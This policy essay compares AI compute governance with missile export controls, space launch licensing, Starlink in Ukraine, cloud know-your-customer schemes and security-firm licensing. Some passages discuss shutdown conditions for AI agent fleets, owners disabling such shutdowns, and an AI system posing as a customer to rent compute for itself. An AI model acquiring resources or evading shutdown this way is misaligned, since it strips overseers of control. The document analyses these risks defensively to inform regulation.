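The United States is also moving to loosen its export controls on space launchers. A space transportation policy of 20 August 2026 gave the State and Commerce departments until 18 December to update their controls so that American companies can sell more to allies. *(Still) Awaiting Launch* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the change because foreign firms now win customers by advertising products that need no American licence. Van Diepen expects instead that American exports will help foreign rocket makers become competitors. Both accounts are plausible, and both suggest that suppliers become less willing to restrict sales once they see that they are losing a market.

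### Launching abroad without sharing the rocket

A technology safeguards agreement lets a company launch an American rocket or satellite from another country without teaching that country how to build one. The United States has such agreements with Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and Brazil. The British agreement is meant to prevent unauthorised access to or transfer of American launch technology (UK government, 2020). According to the Norwegian government's *Norway signs space agreement with the US*, American officials would not let a commercial launcher go to a Norwegian spaceport without one.

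The Australian government marks out areas around the rocket that only approved people may enter, and American staff keep control of the hardware, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Australians may take possession of it only in urgent circumstances and under agreed procedures. The launch still needs an Australian licence, and the Australian Space Agency says that Australian authorities keep their legal powers. Australia gains launches and income but no rocket technology. The Jeff Bleich Centre, at Flinders University, notes that the government may not spend the income from American launches on developing new rockets, although it may add the money to general revenue. The government could therefore easily get round the restriction by funding rockets from other taxes.

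Such terms can be hard to accept. Opposition politicians in Brazil resisted an agreement in 2003 because it would give Americans access to the Alcântara launch base, according to Airport Technology. Brazil and the United States signed one in March 2019.

### What the missile regime slowed

The Arms Control Association reports that the regime has been credited with slowing or stopping several programmes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned the Condor II ballistic missile they were developing together. Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or ended missile or launcher programmes. Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed their ballistic missiles, partly to improve their chances of joining.

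Some of this restraint was temporary. South Korea agreed in 1979 to keep its missiles' range below 180 km, but the United States accepted a limit of 300 km in 2001 and one of 800 km, enough to reach all of North Korea, in 2012.

India, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan went on to deploy missiles with ranges above 1,000 km, with varying amounts of foreign help. India, Iran and North Korea have also put satellites into orbit on their own rockets. Before China promised in 2000 to stop helping other countries build nuclear-capable missiles, it was an important source of technology for Pakistan. North Korea went from buyer to seller, and by 2021 many regarded it as the main source of ballistic missile proliferation.

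Nobody can say how many more states would have built missiles without the regime. It seems to have worked best on governments that wanted good relations with the suppliers or wanted to join it. The others paid more and waited longer, but they found another seller or learned to make the parts.

### The case for treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They argue that compute largely determines what an AI system can do, citing a correlation of more than 95 per cent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Only a few companies can make the chips, and a government can count the chips as it counts fissile material.

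Under the plan, anyone selling advanced chips would apply for a licence that identified the chips, the recipient and any intended transfers. A company with a good record could earn an exemption but would still report every resale or relocation. Officials would visit data centres to check that the declared chips were there, and sealed cameras could monitor them between visits. Operators would have to prove that they had destroyed obsolete chips, because chips reported as scrapped could otherwise be sold on the black market.

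Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep chips from terrorist groups and small pariah states. They expect great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. Their plan therefore has a narrower target than American policy, which has aimed chip controls mainly at China.

The comparison with uranium is weakest for AI agents. A bomb needs a minimum amount of fissile material, and training a leading model needs a very large cluster, but running a finished model may need only one server. Under the assumptions used earlier for the illustrative cluster, eight H100s could run about 160 agents. A small group that stole a capable model, or downloaded one that its developer had published, could do harm with too few chips for any licensing office to notice. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that chip controls are not enough, and also propose protecting models from theft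 and training them to refuse harmful requests.

### American chip controls from 2022 to early 2026

BIS, the part of the US Department of Commerce that licenses such exports, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China on 7 October 2022. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rules, with the stated aim of limiting China's ability to modernise its military. BIS changed the performance limits. From 17 November 2023, it also required a licence to send the chips to a company anywhere in the world if the company or its parent had its headquarters in a country under an American arms embargo. China and more than 20 other countries are under such an embargo, and the rule also covered Macau. Exporters had to notify BIS about some chips just below the limits, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions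 on Advanced Chips*.

These rules left most of the world free to buy, and buyers elsewhere could pass chips on to China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration responded with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required licences worldwide. The diffusion rule, as people came to call it, sorted countries into three tiers, described in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*:

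| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No limit |
| 2 | Most others, including India, Poland, Switzerland and Saudi Arabia | About 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, and up to about 320,000 for a company that met strict security conditions |
| 3 | Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

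The rule limited the number of chips in the middle tier of countries, Tier 2, so that fewer could be diverted, rather than trying to track every chip. American cloud companies could get a general authorisation to build abroad if they kept at least half of their compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one Tier 2 country. BIS also required a licence for the parameters of some advanced models, but exempted models that anyone could download.

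CSIS warned that Tier 2 countries would resent having to stay a generation behind and might cooperate on a less advanced but independent set of AI technologies. The exemption for published models also gave them a reason to rely on free models, many of them Chinese. These effects were never tested, because most of the duties were due to begin on 15 May 2025, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

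In January 2026 BIS relaxed the controls on China itself. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a "total processing performance" (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so the H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The rule also limits how fast the chip can read its memory.

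An exporter must also show that Americans have enough of the chip, get it tested by an independent American laboratory, and confirm that the Chinese buyer will screen remote users. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had supplied 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 200,000 to China, which together would have about two and a half times the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger.

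Under the new policy, a Chinese company could ask for case-by-case review of H200s for a data centre in China, but its subsidiary in another country still faced a presumption of denial. Some exporters doubted that the subsidiary needed a licence at all, because the diffusion rule had absorbed the 2023 requirement and BIS was not enforcing the diffusion rule. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the subsidiary did need one.

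### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A company that cannot buy chips can often rent them. BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that letting someone use a computer over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). American export controls therefore did not stop a Chinese company from training a model in Malaysia on chips it could not lawfully have imported. In early 2025 CSIS cited a projection that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would be leasing 628 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. That is close to the power used for computing at Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

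Technology safeguards agreements show why renting matters more for chips than for rockets. A country that pays for a satellite launch gets a satellite in orbit but is no closer to having a missile. Renting a cluster, however, gives a company the processing power that export controls were meant to deny it, without the company needing to touch the hardware or learn how to make it.

The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies from avoiding the controls by using data centres in third countries. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of compute to companies from embargoed countries. The fullest account, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster, adds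 that data centres already supplying that much have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

At about 15,800 TPP per chip, the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. That is far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but enough to run about 15,000 agents on the earlier assumptions. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of "linked" ones that share work, so a customer could apparently stay below it by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Spreading chips out like this would cripple a training run but matter much less to agents, which can work separately. The rule is therefore better suited to stopping foreign companies from training models than from running agents.

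The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce Secretary judged that these countries carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Qualifying companies with American headquarters or American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale, so an American cloud company can expand in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor would need. BIS also formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, 18 months after it stopped enforcing the rule.

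### Tracking chips, or keeping them at home

Customs papers record a chip's intended destination, but some members of Congress also want a way to verify its actual location. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip controlled chips with location verification and to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. Hendrycks and colleagues support such checks. A chip can exchange signals with several computers at known locations, and the delays show its position to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That is enough to reveal that a chip sold to Singapore is in China, but not that someone in China is remotely using a chip in Singapore.

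A more drastic option is to keep the chips in the United States. *We're going to keep it all in this country* (Hale, 2026) reported on 23 November 2026 that President Trump was looking to ban American companies from building AI data centres abroad. Chips in Texas are harder to smuggle to China than chips in Johor. But the ban would restrict the same American companies that the rule of 16 November had just exempted, and it would fit poorly with the administration's stated wish for the world to adopt American technology. Countries that hoped to host those data centres would have more reason to buy Chinese chips. The ban would also place more of the world's latent coercive capacity under one government.

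### Smuggling, substitutes and effect

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, a range too wide to settle how well the controls work. The low figure equals nearly six of the illustrative clusters, and the high one is almost as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of that year. Either amount would be enough to train leading models if enough of the chips reached the same buyer.

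One large case is still under investigation. Johnson writes that the company Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an inquiry in Singapore and that lawmakers are examining whether American officials mishandled the case. The evidence so far does not establish that Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but if it did, a single intermediary could move a great many chips despite scrutiny from the seller and two governments.

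Even so, the controls have probably had some effect. Companies would have little reason to pay smugglers, or to rent in Malaysia, if they could buy all the chips they wanted at home. Export controls may also be one reason China has so much less AI compute than the United States, although American technology companies' heavy spending on data centres is another.

How far China can replace foreign chips with its own is harder to judge. In early 2025 CSIS estimated that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, was one or two generations behind Nvidia, but the gap may have changed since. Denying chips to Chinese companies gives Huawei guaranteed customers, while selling them Nvidia's H200s gives them more compute now. The missile regime faced a similar choice, and nearly four decades passed before American officials said the technology was no longer rare. Chip controls may lose their effect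 sooner because China, unlike a missile buyer such as Pakistan, is one of the world's largest manufacturing economies.

### Chips that already have an owner

Export controls apply when a chip crosses a border or changes hands. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and belongs to American companies, and no export licence governs what Amazon does with its own chips in Indiana. Controlling sales to foreigners therefore does nothing to stop the owners of the largest clusters, whether companies or governments, from turning them into force.

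BIS has been reluctant to interfere with chips already in use abroad. Its May 2026 guidance let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using their chips but did not define the term, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out. The November rule is broader and, according to Morrison Foerster, can apply when a data centre abroad starts serving customers from embargoed countries years after the original sale, even if the current holder of the chips was not the buyer. But the rule still depends on who the customers are, so an American company that switched its AI agents in Malaysia from customer service to attacking a power grid would not need a licence under it, though it would break other laws.

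A supplier keeps some power over an owner because it can refuse to sell the next generation of chips. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that AI hardware doubles in performance every 1.9 years, so an operator that lost its supply would soon fall behind its competitors. The threat of losing supply could deter a company that plans to stay in business for a decade, but it would do little to deter someone who needed the agents for only a week, because the chips already installed would keep running.

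## Licensing the operator of rockets, satellites and large data centres

Unlike an export control, an operating licence binds owners at home for as long as the asset runs. Under this approach, private parties may hold assets that could be turned into force if they get permission first, meet continuing duties and accept supervision, while their home state is responsible to other states for what they do. Space law is the closest model because it makes governments responsible for privately owned and operated rockets and satellites.

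### Why governments answer for private rockets

In the early 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to leave room for companies. Their compromise became Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Companies may operate in space, but their activities "require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", which also bears international responsibility for them.

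A state is not normally responsible for a private company's conduct unless it directed or controlled the company, or later adopted the conduct as its own. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty has no such condition, so a government can be responsible for a satellite it knows nothing about. Each state decides how to supervise its companies, and most states with a space industry use licences.

Under Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, liability for damage falls on the state that launches an object, the state that procures the launch, and the state whose territory or facility the launcher uses. If a British firm hired an American company to launch from New Zealand, all three governments could face a claim. The *Convention on International Liability for Damage* (1972) makes them "absolutely liable" for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim's government need not prove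 fault, as it must for a collision in orbit. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million.

Governments can be liable for damage caused by private launches, which gives them a financial reason to check those launches in advance. But the liability rules deal with physical damage, such as debris hitting a house. Lawyers generally do not read them as covering losses from a failed satellite signal.

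### How an American launch licence works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches in the United States. Since March 2026, all of them have come under one set of rules, Part 450 (FAA, 2026). An applicant consults the agency and then goes through several reviews.

In the policy review, officials consider whether the flight would harm national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations. The FAA consults the Defense and State Departments, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and others (FAA, 2023), but the Secretary of Transportation makes the final decision.

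The payload review covers what the rocket carries. The federal rule *Payload review and determination* (eCFR) requires the payload's owner to already hold every other licence it needs, and the launch must not endanger the public, property or the national interests covered by the policy review. The FAA leaves communications satellites to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and commercial satellites that photograph the Earth to the Commerce Department, and the government's own payloads are exempt. No single agency therefore reviews everything a private satellite network could do.

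For the safety review, eCFR's *Safety Requirements* sets a limit of one expected casualty per 10,000 launches among the public, not counting people in aircraft, whom a separate rule protects. To find the expected number, the operator multiplies the chance of each accident by the average number of people it would hurt, and adds the results. If a rocket has a 2 per cent chance of breaking up over a coastal region, and a break-up there would cause 0.004 casualties on average, that adds 0.02 × 0.004 = 0.00008 to the total. The flight stays within the limit of 0.0001 if all its other risks add no more than 0.00002. There is also a limit for each individual member of the public, who may not face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty.

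A launch can have an acceptable average risk and still carry a small chance of disaster, so the operator must also consider what would happen if the rocket failed. The operator can show that no foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, prove to the FAA that the rocket is reliable enough, or install a system that can end the flight. In the example, a failure could cause more than 0.001 expected casualties, so the operator would need such a system or a record of reliability that the FAA accepts. If the figure is above 0.01, an operator that relies on ending the flight must use a system built to a stricter standard.

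The FAA defines a flight safety system as one that ends a flight in a controlled way, by breaking up the vehicle or by means such as cutting its engines. The operator sets flight limits before launch, allowing for the delay between a violation and the system's response. The system must end the flight if the rocket crosses a limit, or if tracking fails and the rocket could cross one undetected. But the operator must avoid setting limits where ending the flight would put more people at risk than letting it continue.

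The operator must also have a mission director, who gives the final approval, and a safety official, who independently checks compliance and has direct access to the director. The director must address all the safety official's concerns. After each flight, the operator must review the data and deal with any anomaly that affects public safety before flying again.

The operator also buys insurance up to the "maximum probable loss" that the FAA calculates, typically $100 million to $500 million according to PolicyRisk. The federal government may cover larger claims, up to a ceiling, if Congress approves the money. Taxpayers therefore carry much of the risk of a rare, very large accident.

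### Looser rules in 2026

In July 2026 the FAA proposed to waive requirements under 13 environmental and natural-resource laws for space licences. The FAA explains that the law lets the Secretary of Transportation waive a requirement that is not necessary to protect public health and safety, property, national security or foreign policy. The agency promised faster and easier approvals in its announcement, FAA's *LIFTOFF* (2026). According to FLYING, environmental groups oppose the plan because of past ecological damage, and aviation-safety advocates fear more debris and more disrupted flights. The magazine also reports a projection of more than 4,000 space operations over the next decade. If 4,000 operations each just met the casualty limit, the expected total would be 0.4 casualties among people outside aircraft, so the groups' concerns are mostly about harms that this limit does not cover.

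In October, the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* set out proposals that mainly concern paperwork, such as electronic applications and a single submission for three safety analyses. The proposals of 5 November, described in the department's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*, go further. One would define when ending a flight isn't mandatory and let operators switch the abort capability on and off during flight. The department says safety standards will not suffer, and it plans a larger overhaul in 2027.

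Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) describes how both agencies are confining their reviews to the interests that Congress expressly assigned to them, instead of weighing every effect of a project. An agency that licensed computing clusters in this way would check only for the harms named in its statute. If Congress listed theft and electricity use but not coercion, a company could meet every condition of its licence while preparing its AI agents for an attack.

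### Licences for signals and images

A satellite operator needs permission to transmit. The FCC assigns frequencies to American networks, governments coordinate them through the International Telecommunication Union, and each country decides whether a foreign network may serve its territory. Iran complained to the union that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, was operating there without permission. In 2023 and 2024 a board of the union urged the United States and Norway, which had registered parts of the network, to have the terminals in Iran disabled. Iran knew which governments to hold responsible but could not compel them to act, and Iranians went on using smuggled terminals.

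Operators of commercial imaging satellites need a separate licence under a 1992 American law. During periods of heightened national security concern, the Commerce Department can order some licensees to limit what they photograph or whom they supply, a power known as shutter control. Rules from 2020 sort satellite systems by how easily customers could get similar images elsewhere. If foreign companies already sell comparable images, the American operator faces few conditions, because restricting its images would keep little secret.

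In practice the US government has often found it easier to control satellite images by paying for them than by restricting the satellites. When the war in Afghanistan began in 2001, the Pentagon bought exclusive rights to images of the region from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. In March 2025 the United States cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images that it supplied through a government programme, which it could do as the paying customer. Even so, shutter control gives the government a legal power to limit imaging in a crisis, on conditions the operator knows when it takes the licence. American law contained no equally clear arrangement for a communications network in another country's war.

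### Starlink in Ukraine

On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the Ukrainian minister Mykhailo Fedorov publicly asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, for Starlink terminals. Musk announced within hours that the service was active in Ukraine. Soldiers soon used it to communicate, direct artillery and fly drones, without any change to the satellites.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink was already off there, and Musk refused an emergency request to turn it on. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk at first stated that he had ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast, which Isaacson later corrected. Musk said that agreeing to the request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also pointed to American sanctions on Crimea, which meant that SpaceX needed government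 approval. He said he would have complied with an order from the president, but he received none and the service stayed off.

A second episode that month is disputed. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, where Ukrainian forces were advancing. According to its sources, troops lost their connections and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, a private citizen affected a battle without breaking any known condition of his company's licences.

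That autumn, SpaceX also told the Pentagon it could not keep paying for the service, which it expected to cost nearly $400 million over the next 12 months. Musk then said the company would keep paying. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, because it had never intended Starlink as a weapon.

Contracts then settled some of what the licences had left open. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine but kept the terms secret. Isaacson writes that SpaceX also sold the American military a separate service, Starshield, and let the government decide how to use it. Poland has paid for about half of Ukraine's terminals. In March 2025 Musk promised on social media that SpaceX would never turn off its terminals in Ukraine, but a court would not readily enforce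 such a promise.

In early 2026, after finding Starlink terminals on Russian attack drones, Ukraine agreed with SpaceX that owners in Ukraine would have to register their terminals for a list of approved devices. In February, SpaceX blocked terminals that were not on the list, and Russian units that relied on smuggled ones lost their connections. Because SpaceX now controlled access by device instead of by area, it could block Russian forces without also cutting off Ukrainian ones.

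| Decision | What law or contract settled | What SpaceX decided |
|---|---|---|
| Launching and transmitting | FAA and FCC licences | The network's design and when to build it |
| Serving Ukraine, 2022 | Ukraine's consent | Whether to offer the service |
| Refusing coverage off Crimea, 2022 | Sanctions required US approval | Whether to seek that approval |
| Reported cut around Kherson, 2022 | No known rule | Everything |
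| Limits on drones, 2023 | Terms of service, which SpaceX wrote | Which uses went too far |
| Military service from 2023 | A Pentagon contract with secret terms | Whatever the contract left open |
| Approving terminals, 2026 | Ukrainian registration; sanctions on Russia | How to block the rest |

The United States authorised and supervised Starlink, as the Outer Space Treaty requires, but its licences dealt with debris, interference and accidents. SpaceX made the most important decisions about the network in 2022. Governments gained control over some of those decisions only later, mainly by paying for it.

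### What a cluster licence would cover

A launch licence covers a specific activity by a specific company, but a cluster often has an owner and one or more tenants. A government would therefore have to choose what to license:

| Licensed | Suitable conditions | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The site | Guards, network security, emergency shutdown | A new customer or new instructions |
| The owner | Fit management, approval of a sale, rules for all its sites | Developers that rent their chips |
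| The customer | Proof of identity, a declared purpose, reports of incidents | The owner's own use, and customers who change their plans |
| The training run | Safety tests before and after training | Fleets that use an existing model |

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines licences for training AI models, publishing their parameters and offering online access to them. Mark and Scher compare these licences with the certification of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors, all of which require proof of safety in advance. A reactor's owner needs permission to build it and permission to operate it, and must include features that prevent accidents. Mark and Scher suggest similar safeguards for AI, such as keeping a system off outside networks and preventing anyone from copying the model out.

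A licence for each training run would address the risk that a new model is unsafe, but it would do little to stop existing agents from being redirected. A licence for the site and its owner, which required the owner to report large customers, would address redirection better. Its main advantage over export control is that the state would keep its influence after the sale. It could add conditions when new dangers appeared, or withdraw the licence from an owner who broke the rules. Other governments would also know which state to approach about harm.

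### Conditions on security and shutdown

Security conditions are the easiest to write. The owner would have to protect the site and its networks so that outsiders could not steal a model or take over the agents. The state and the owner would mostly want the same protections.

Regulators could model a shutdown condition on the flight safety rules. The operator would define limits in advance, such as a ban on agents trying to enter a power company's control system without its permission. It would have to stop the agents if they crossed a limit, or if monitoring failed and they might cross one undetected. The rules would have to account for delay, as they do for a rocket. On the illustrative cluster, a five-minute delay would let agents write another 15 billion tokens.

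The FAA's concern that ending a flight can increase the danger also applies to data centres. Cutting power to a whole cluster might stop an attack but also interrupt computing for a hospital that uses the same site. A sensible licence would require the operator to be able to stop one customer or fleet at a time, and to practise doing so.

The casualty limit is much harder to copy. Engineers can estimate how often rockets fail, where debris would fall and how many people live there. Nobody has comparable data on how often agents running on a cluster get out of control or how many people they would hurt. A limit of one expected casualty in 10,000 would look precise but rest on guesses. Flight safety systems guard against a company's mistakes, and the company wants them to work. But an owner who meant to use agents for coercion would try to disable the shutdown or set the limits so that they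 never applied.

### Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

Banks must check who their customers are and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes the same for companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute. A provider would verify each large customer, keep records, report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government, and refuse those the government had barred. Egan and Heim note that a provider can cut off access at any time. They also say the checks should keep an AI system from posing as a customer and renting computers for itself.

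*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies secure models, keep records, verify what customers report and enforce the rules, for example by refusing a developer that lacks a required licence. The paper finds that providers can probably use billing data and basic technical data to distinguish a large training run from inference and estimate how much compute each used. They cannot establish what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues also want the duties to cover companies that use their own chips, so that a developer cannot avoid them by calling itself an internal user.

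American policy moved partly in this direction. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order's customer checks covered only foreigners, so they would not have applied to a domestic company that used its AI agents against people in the United States. Heim and colleagues argued for extending the checks to Americans.

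Egan and Heim would apply the duties to customers whose total computation exceeds a threshold. Providers can work out that total from the chip-hours they bill. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 of the illustrative chips for 30 days. Training a model at 40 per cent of the chips' top speed would use about 10²⁵ FLOP. Running 100,000 agents on the same chips at 10 per cent of top speed would use a quarter as much, so a threshold set at the training run's total would not cover the agents. The customer could also split its order among five providers, each of which would see only a fifth of the total unless they shared records. Egan and Heim's proposal covers model development and leaves large-scale inference for later work.

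Even a complete identity check reveals little about what a customer will use the service for. SpaceX could exclude Russian units in 2026 because Ukraine knew which terminals belonged to its own side. But a police ministry or a well-known company would pass a cloud provider's checks under its real name. If it then switched its agents from detecting fraud to tracking protesters, the provider would still see a verified customer running about as much inference as before.

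### Regulating the developer as a whole

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large companies that develop AI instead of particular models or uses. For example, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any entity that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. They expect five to ten American firms to be at the frontier, few enough for a small regulator to know well.

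Financial regulators often oversee the firm rather than each product, because a safe product can suddenly become dangerous if the bank behind it is mismanaged. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI is more like banking. A company can change a model, connect it to new tools or combine it with others, and regulators would struggle to decide when the result counted as a new model that needed its own approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that hundreds of small models working together are safer than one large model merely because each took less compute to train.

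Regulating the developer itself would address agent fleets better than a training licence. It would cover fleets that a developer ran for its own purposes and never sold, as well as threats from the developer's own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan set out a range of possible duties without choosing among them. The lightest is regular disclosure, followed by outside audits and a chief risk officer who reports to the board, and the heaviest is oversight as intensive as a nuclear plant's. The risk officer would resemble the launch operator's safety official, whose concerns the mission director must address.

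Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the objection that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. They reply that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that so few firms could plausibly be at the frontier that the split would be obvious. They worry more that, if dangerous capabilities spread widely, many of the people who could misuse them would work outside the largest developers. They admit that they have no very good answer for those cases.

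A company that only builds and rents out data centres may spend nothing on developing AI, so the sample definition would leave it out even if it owned one of the largest clusters in the world. The definition would probably also leave out a ministry that ran a downloaded model on its own chips. Governments could combine different triggers. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, does this by placing its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. But that law still applies to developers, so it would not cover a company that only rents out data centres.

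### Answering for harm in another country

Suppose AI agents that an American company runs in a Malaysian data centre shut down a port in Indonesia. If compute had its own version of Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, Malaysia, as the state where the chips were, and the United States, as the operator's home state, could both owe compensation, even if neither had known of the attack. Indonesia would not have to prove that either government was careless.

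General international law offers Indonesia less. States must make reasonable efforts to stop people from using their territory to harm other states, a duty known as due diligence, but lawyers disagree about how far it applies to cyber operations. *From Compute to Coercion* (2026) proposes that states meet this duty, where it applies, by regulating compute providers. The rules would depend on how severe and likely the harm was, what the state and provider knew, and how much control the provider had over its customer. They could include identity checks, record preservation, targeted suspensions and reports of defined high-risk activity. The aim is to address operations that each stay below the level of force but together build up pressure on a country.

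Under this approach, Malaysia would be responsible for its own negligence, but not automatically for the damage. A government that required reasonable checks could have met its duty even if an attack succeeded. This protects victims less, but states are more likely to accept it. Governments agreed to broad responsibility for space in 1967, when private companies had barely begun to operate there. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and can already see that it would face most of the claims under a similar rule for AI.

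Proof would also be harder than in space. Investigators can usually trace a large piece of debris to a launch, but an attacker can route traffic through several countries. A claim against the home state would therefore depend on the records its own companies kept.

### Capture, delay and free speech

A regulator can come to serve the industry it supervises. American law requires the FAA to promote commercial space as well as protect the public, and the Transportation Department now presents looser licensing as a way to secure American dominance. An AI regulator would face similar pressure, and it would supervise fewer companies, which would employ many of the experts. The government might also depend on those companies for its own work, so a threat to withdraw a licence would be hard to believe. Detailed conditions would favour large firms that could afford compliance staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan's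 high spending limit would spare start-ups but would not weaken the ties between the government and the largest firms.

A government can also capture the company it licenses. If it can close a cluster by withdrawing the licence, it can press the owner to help with surveillance or attacks. Space law gives little protection against this, because it rests on the assumption that the danger comes from the company and that the state restrains it. A licence for clusters would need outside checks, such as published reasons for each decision and appeals to a court, or it could increase the coercive power it was meant to control.

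Speed is a more practical problem. The FAA has 180 days by law to decide on a launch application. That could be fast enough for licensing a site, since even Colossus 2 took longer to bring its first chips online, but it would be too slow for approving each customer or new use. The rules also change slowly. Part 450 took effect in 2021, but the FAA did not finish moving operators over to it until March 2026. Mark and Scher consider slow rule-making the largest obstacle to AI licensing, and argue that Congress would first have to pass a new law giving an agency the power.

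In the United States, a licence could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher conclude that the amendment probably protects the algorithms that researchers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with models, but not a model's parameters, which are instructions to a machine. They cite Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program without the arms-export licence that the government required. A federal district court ruled in 1996 that his software was speech. The Supreme Court has never decided the issue.

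If courts did treat a model as speech, requiring approval before its release would be a "prior restraint", a limit on expression imposed in advance. Mark and Scher think courts could uphold such a licensing scheme if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. Courts would apply a moderate test to a rule that covered models regardless of what they said. A rule that targeted particular content, such as instructions for biological weapons, would have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher expect a ban on publishing AI research to be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

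A licence for chips and buildings would avoid most First Amendment problems, because the amendment does not cover hardware. But an operator turns a fleet of AI agents into a force by changing its instructions, and a court would be more likely to treat a licence as a restriction on speech the more closely the licence controlled those instructions.

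## Licensing organised private force, from security firms to fleets of AI agents

A private security company is the closest existing counterpart to a fleet of AI agents, because it can become a force almost as soon as its owner gives the order. Most states allow such companies but license the organisation itself. They want to know who commands the guards, who the guards are, what weapons they carry and which jobs the company accepts. An equivalent licence for AI would go to whoever directs a fleet, regardless of the chips or model it runs on. A customer that split its agents among several data centres to stay below each one's threshold would still need a licence for the whole fleet.

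### How South Africa licenses guards

South Africa's private security regulator had about 2.7 million people registered in 2023. About 580,000 of them were working as guards, more than the country's police and army combined. The Private Security Industry Regulation Act of 2001 requires both security companies and individual guards to register. Britain mainly licenses individuals, and company approval is voluntary.

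A South African guard must be an adult citizen or permanent resident, complete training for the work and pass a criminal record check. A conviction for a listed offence in the past ten years normally rules an applicant out. Former soldiers, police and intelligence officers need a clearance certificate, and serving ones cannot register. The people who run a company must also qualify, so a convicted criminal cannot get around the check by hiring guards with clean records.

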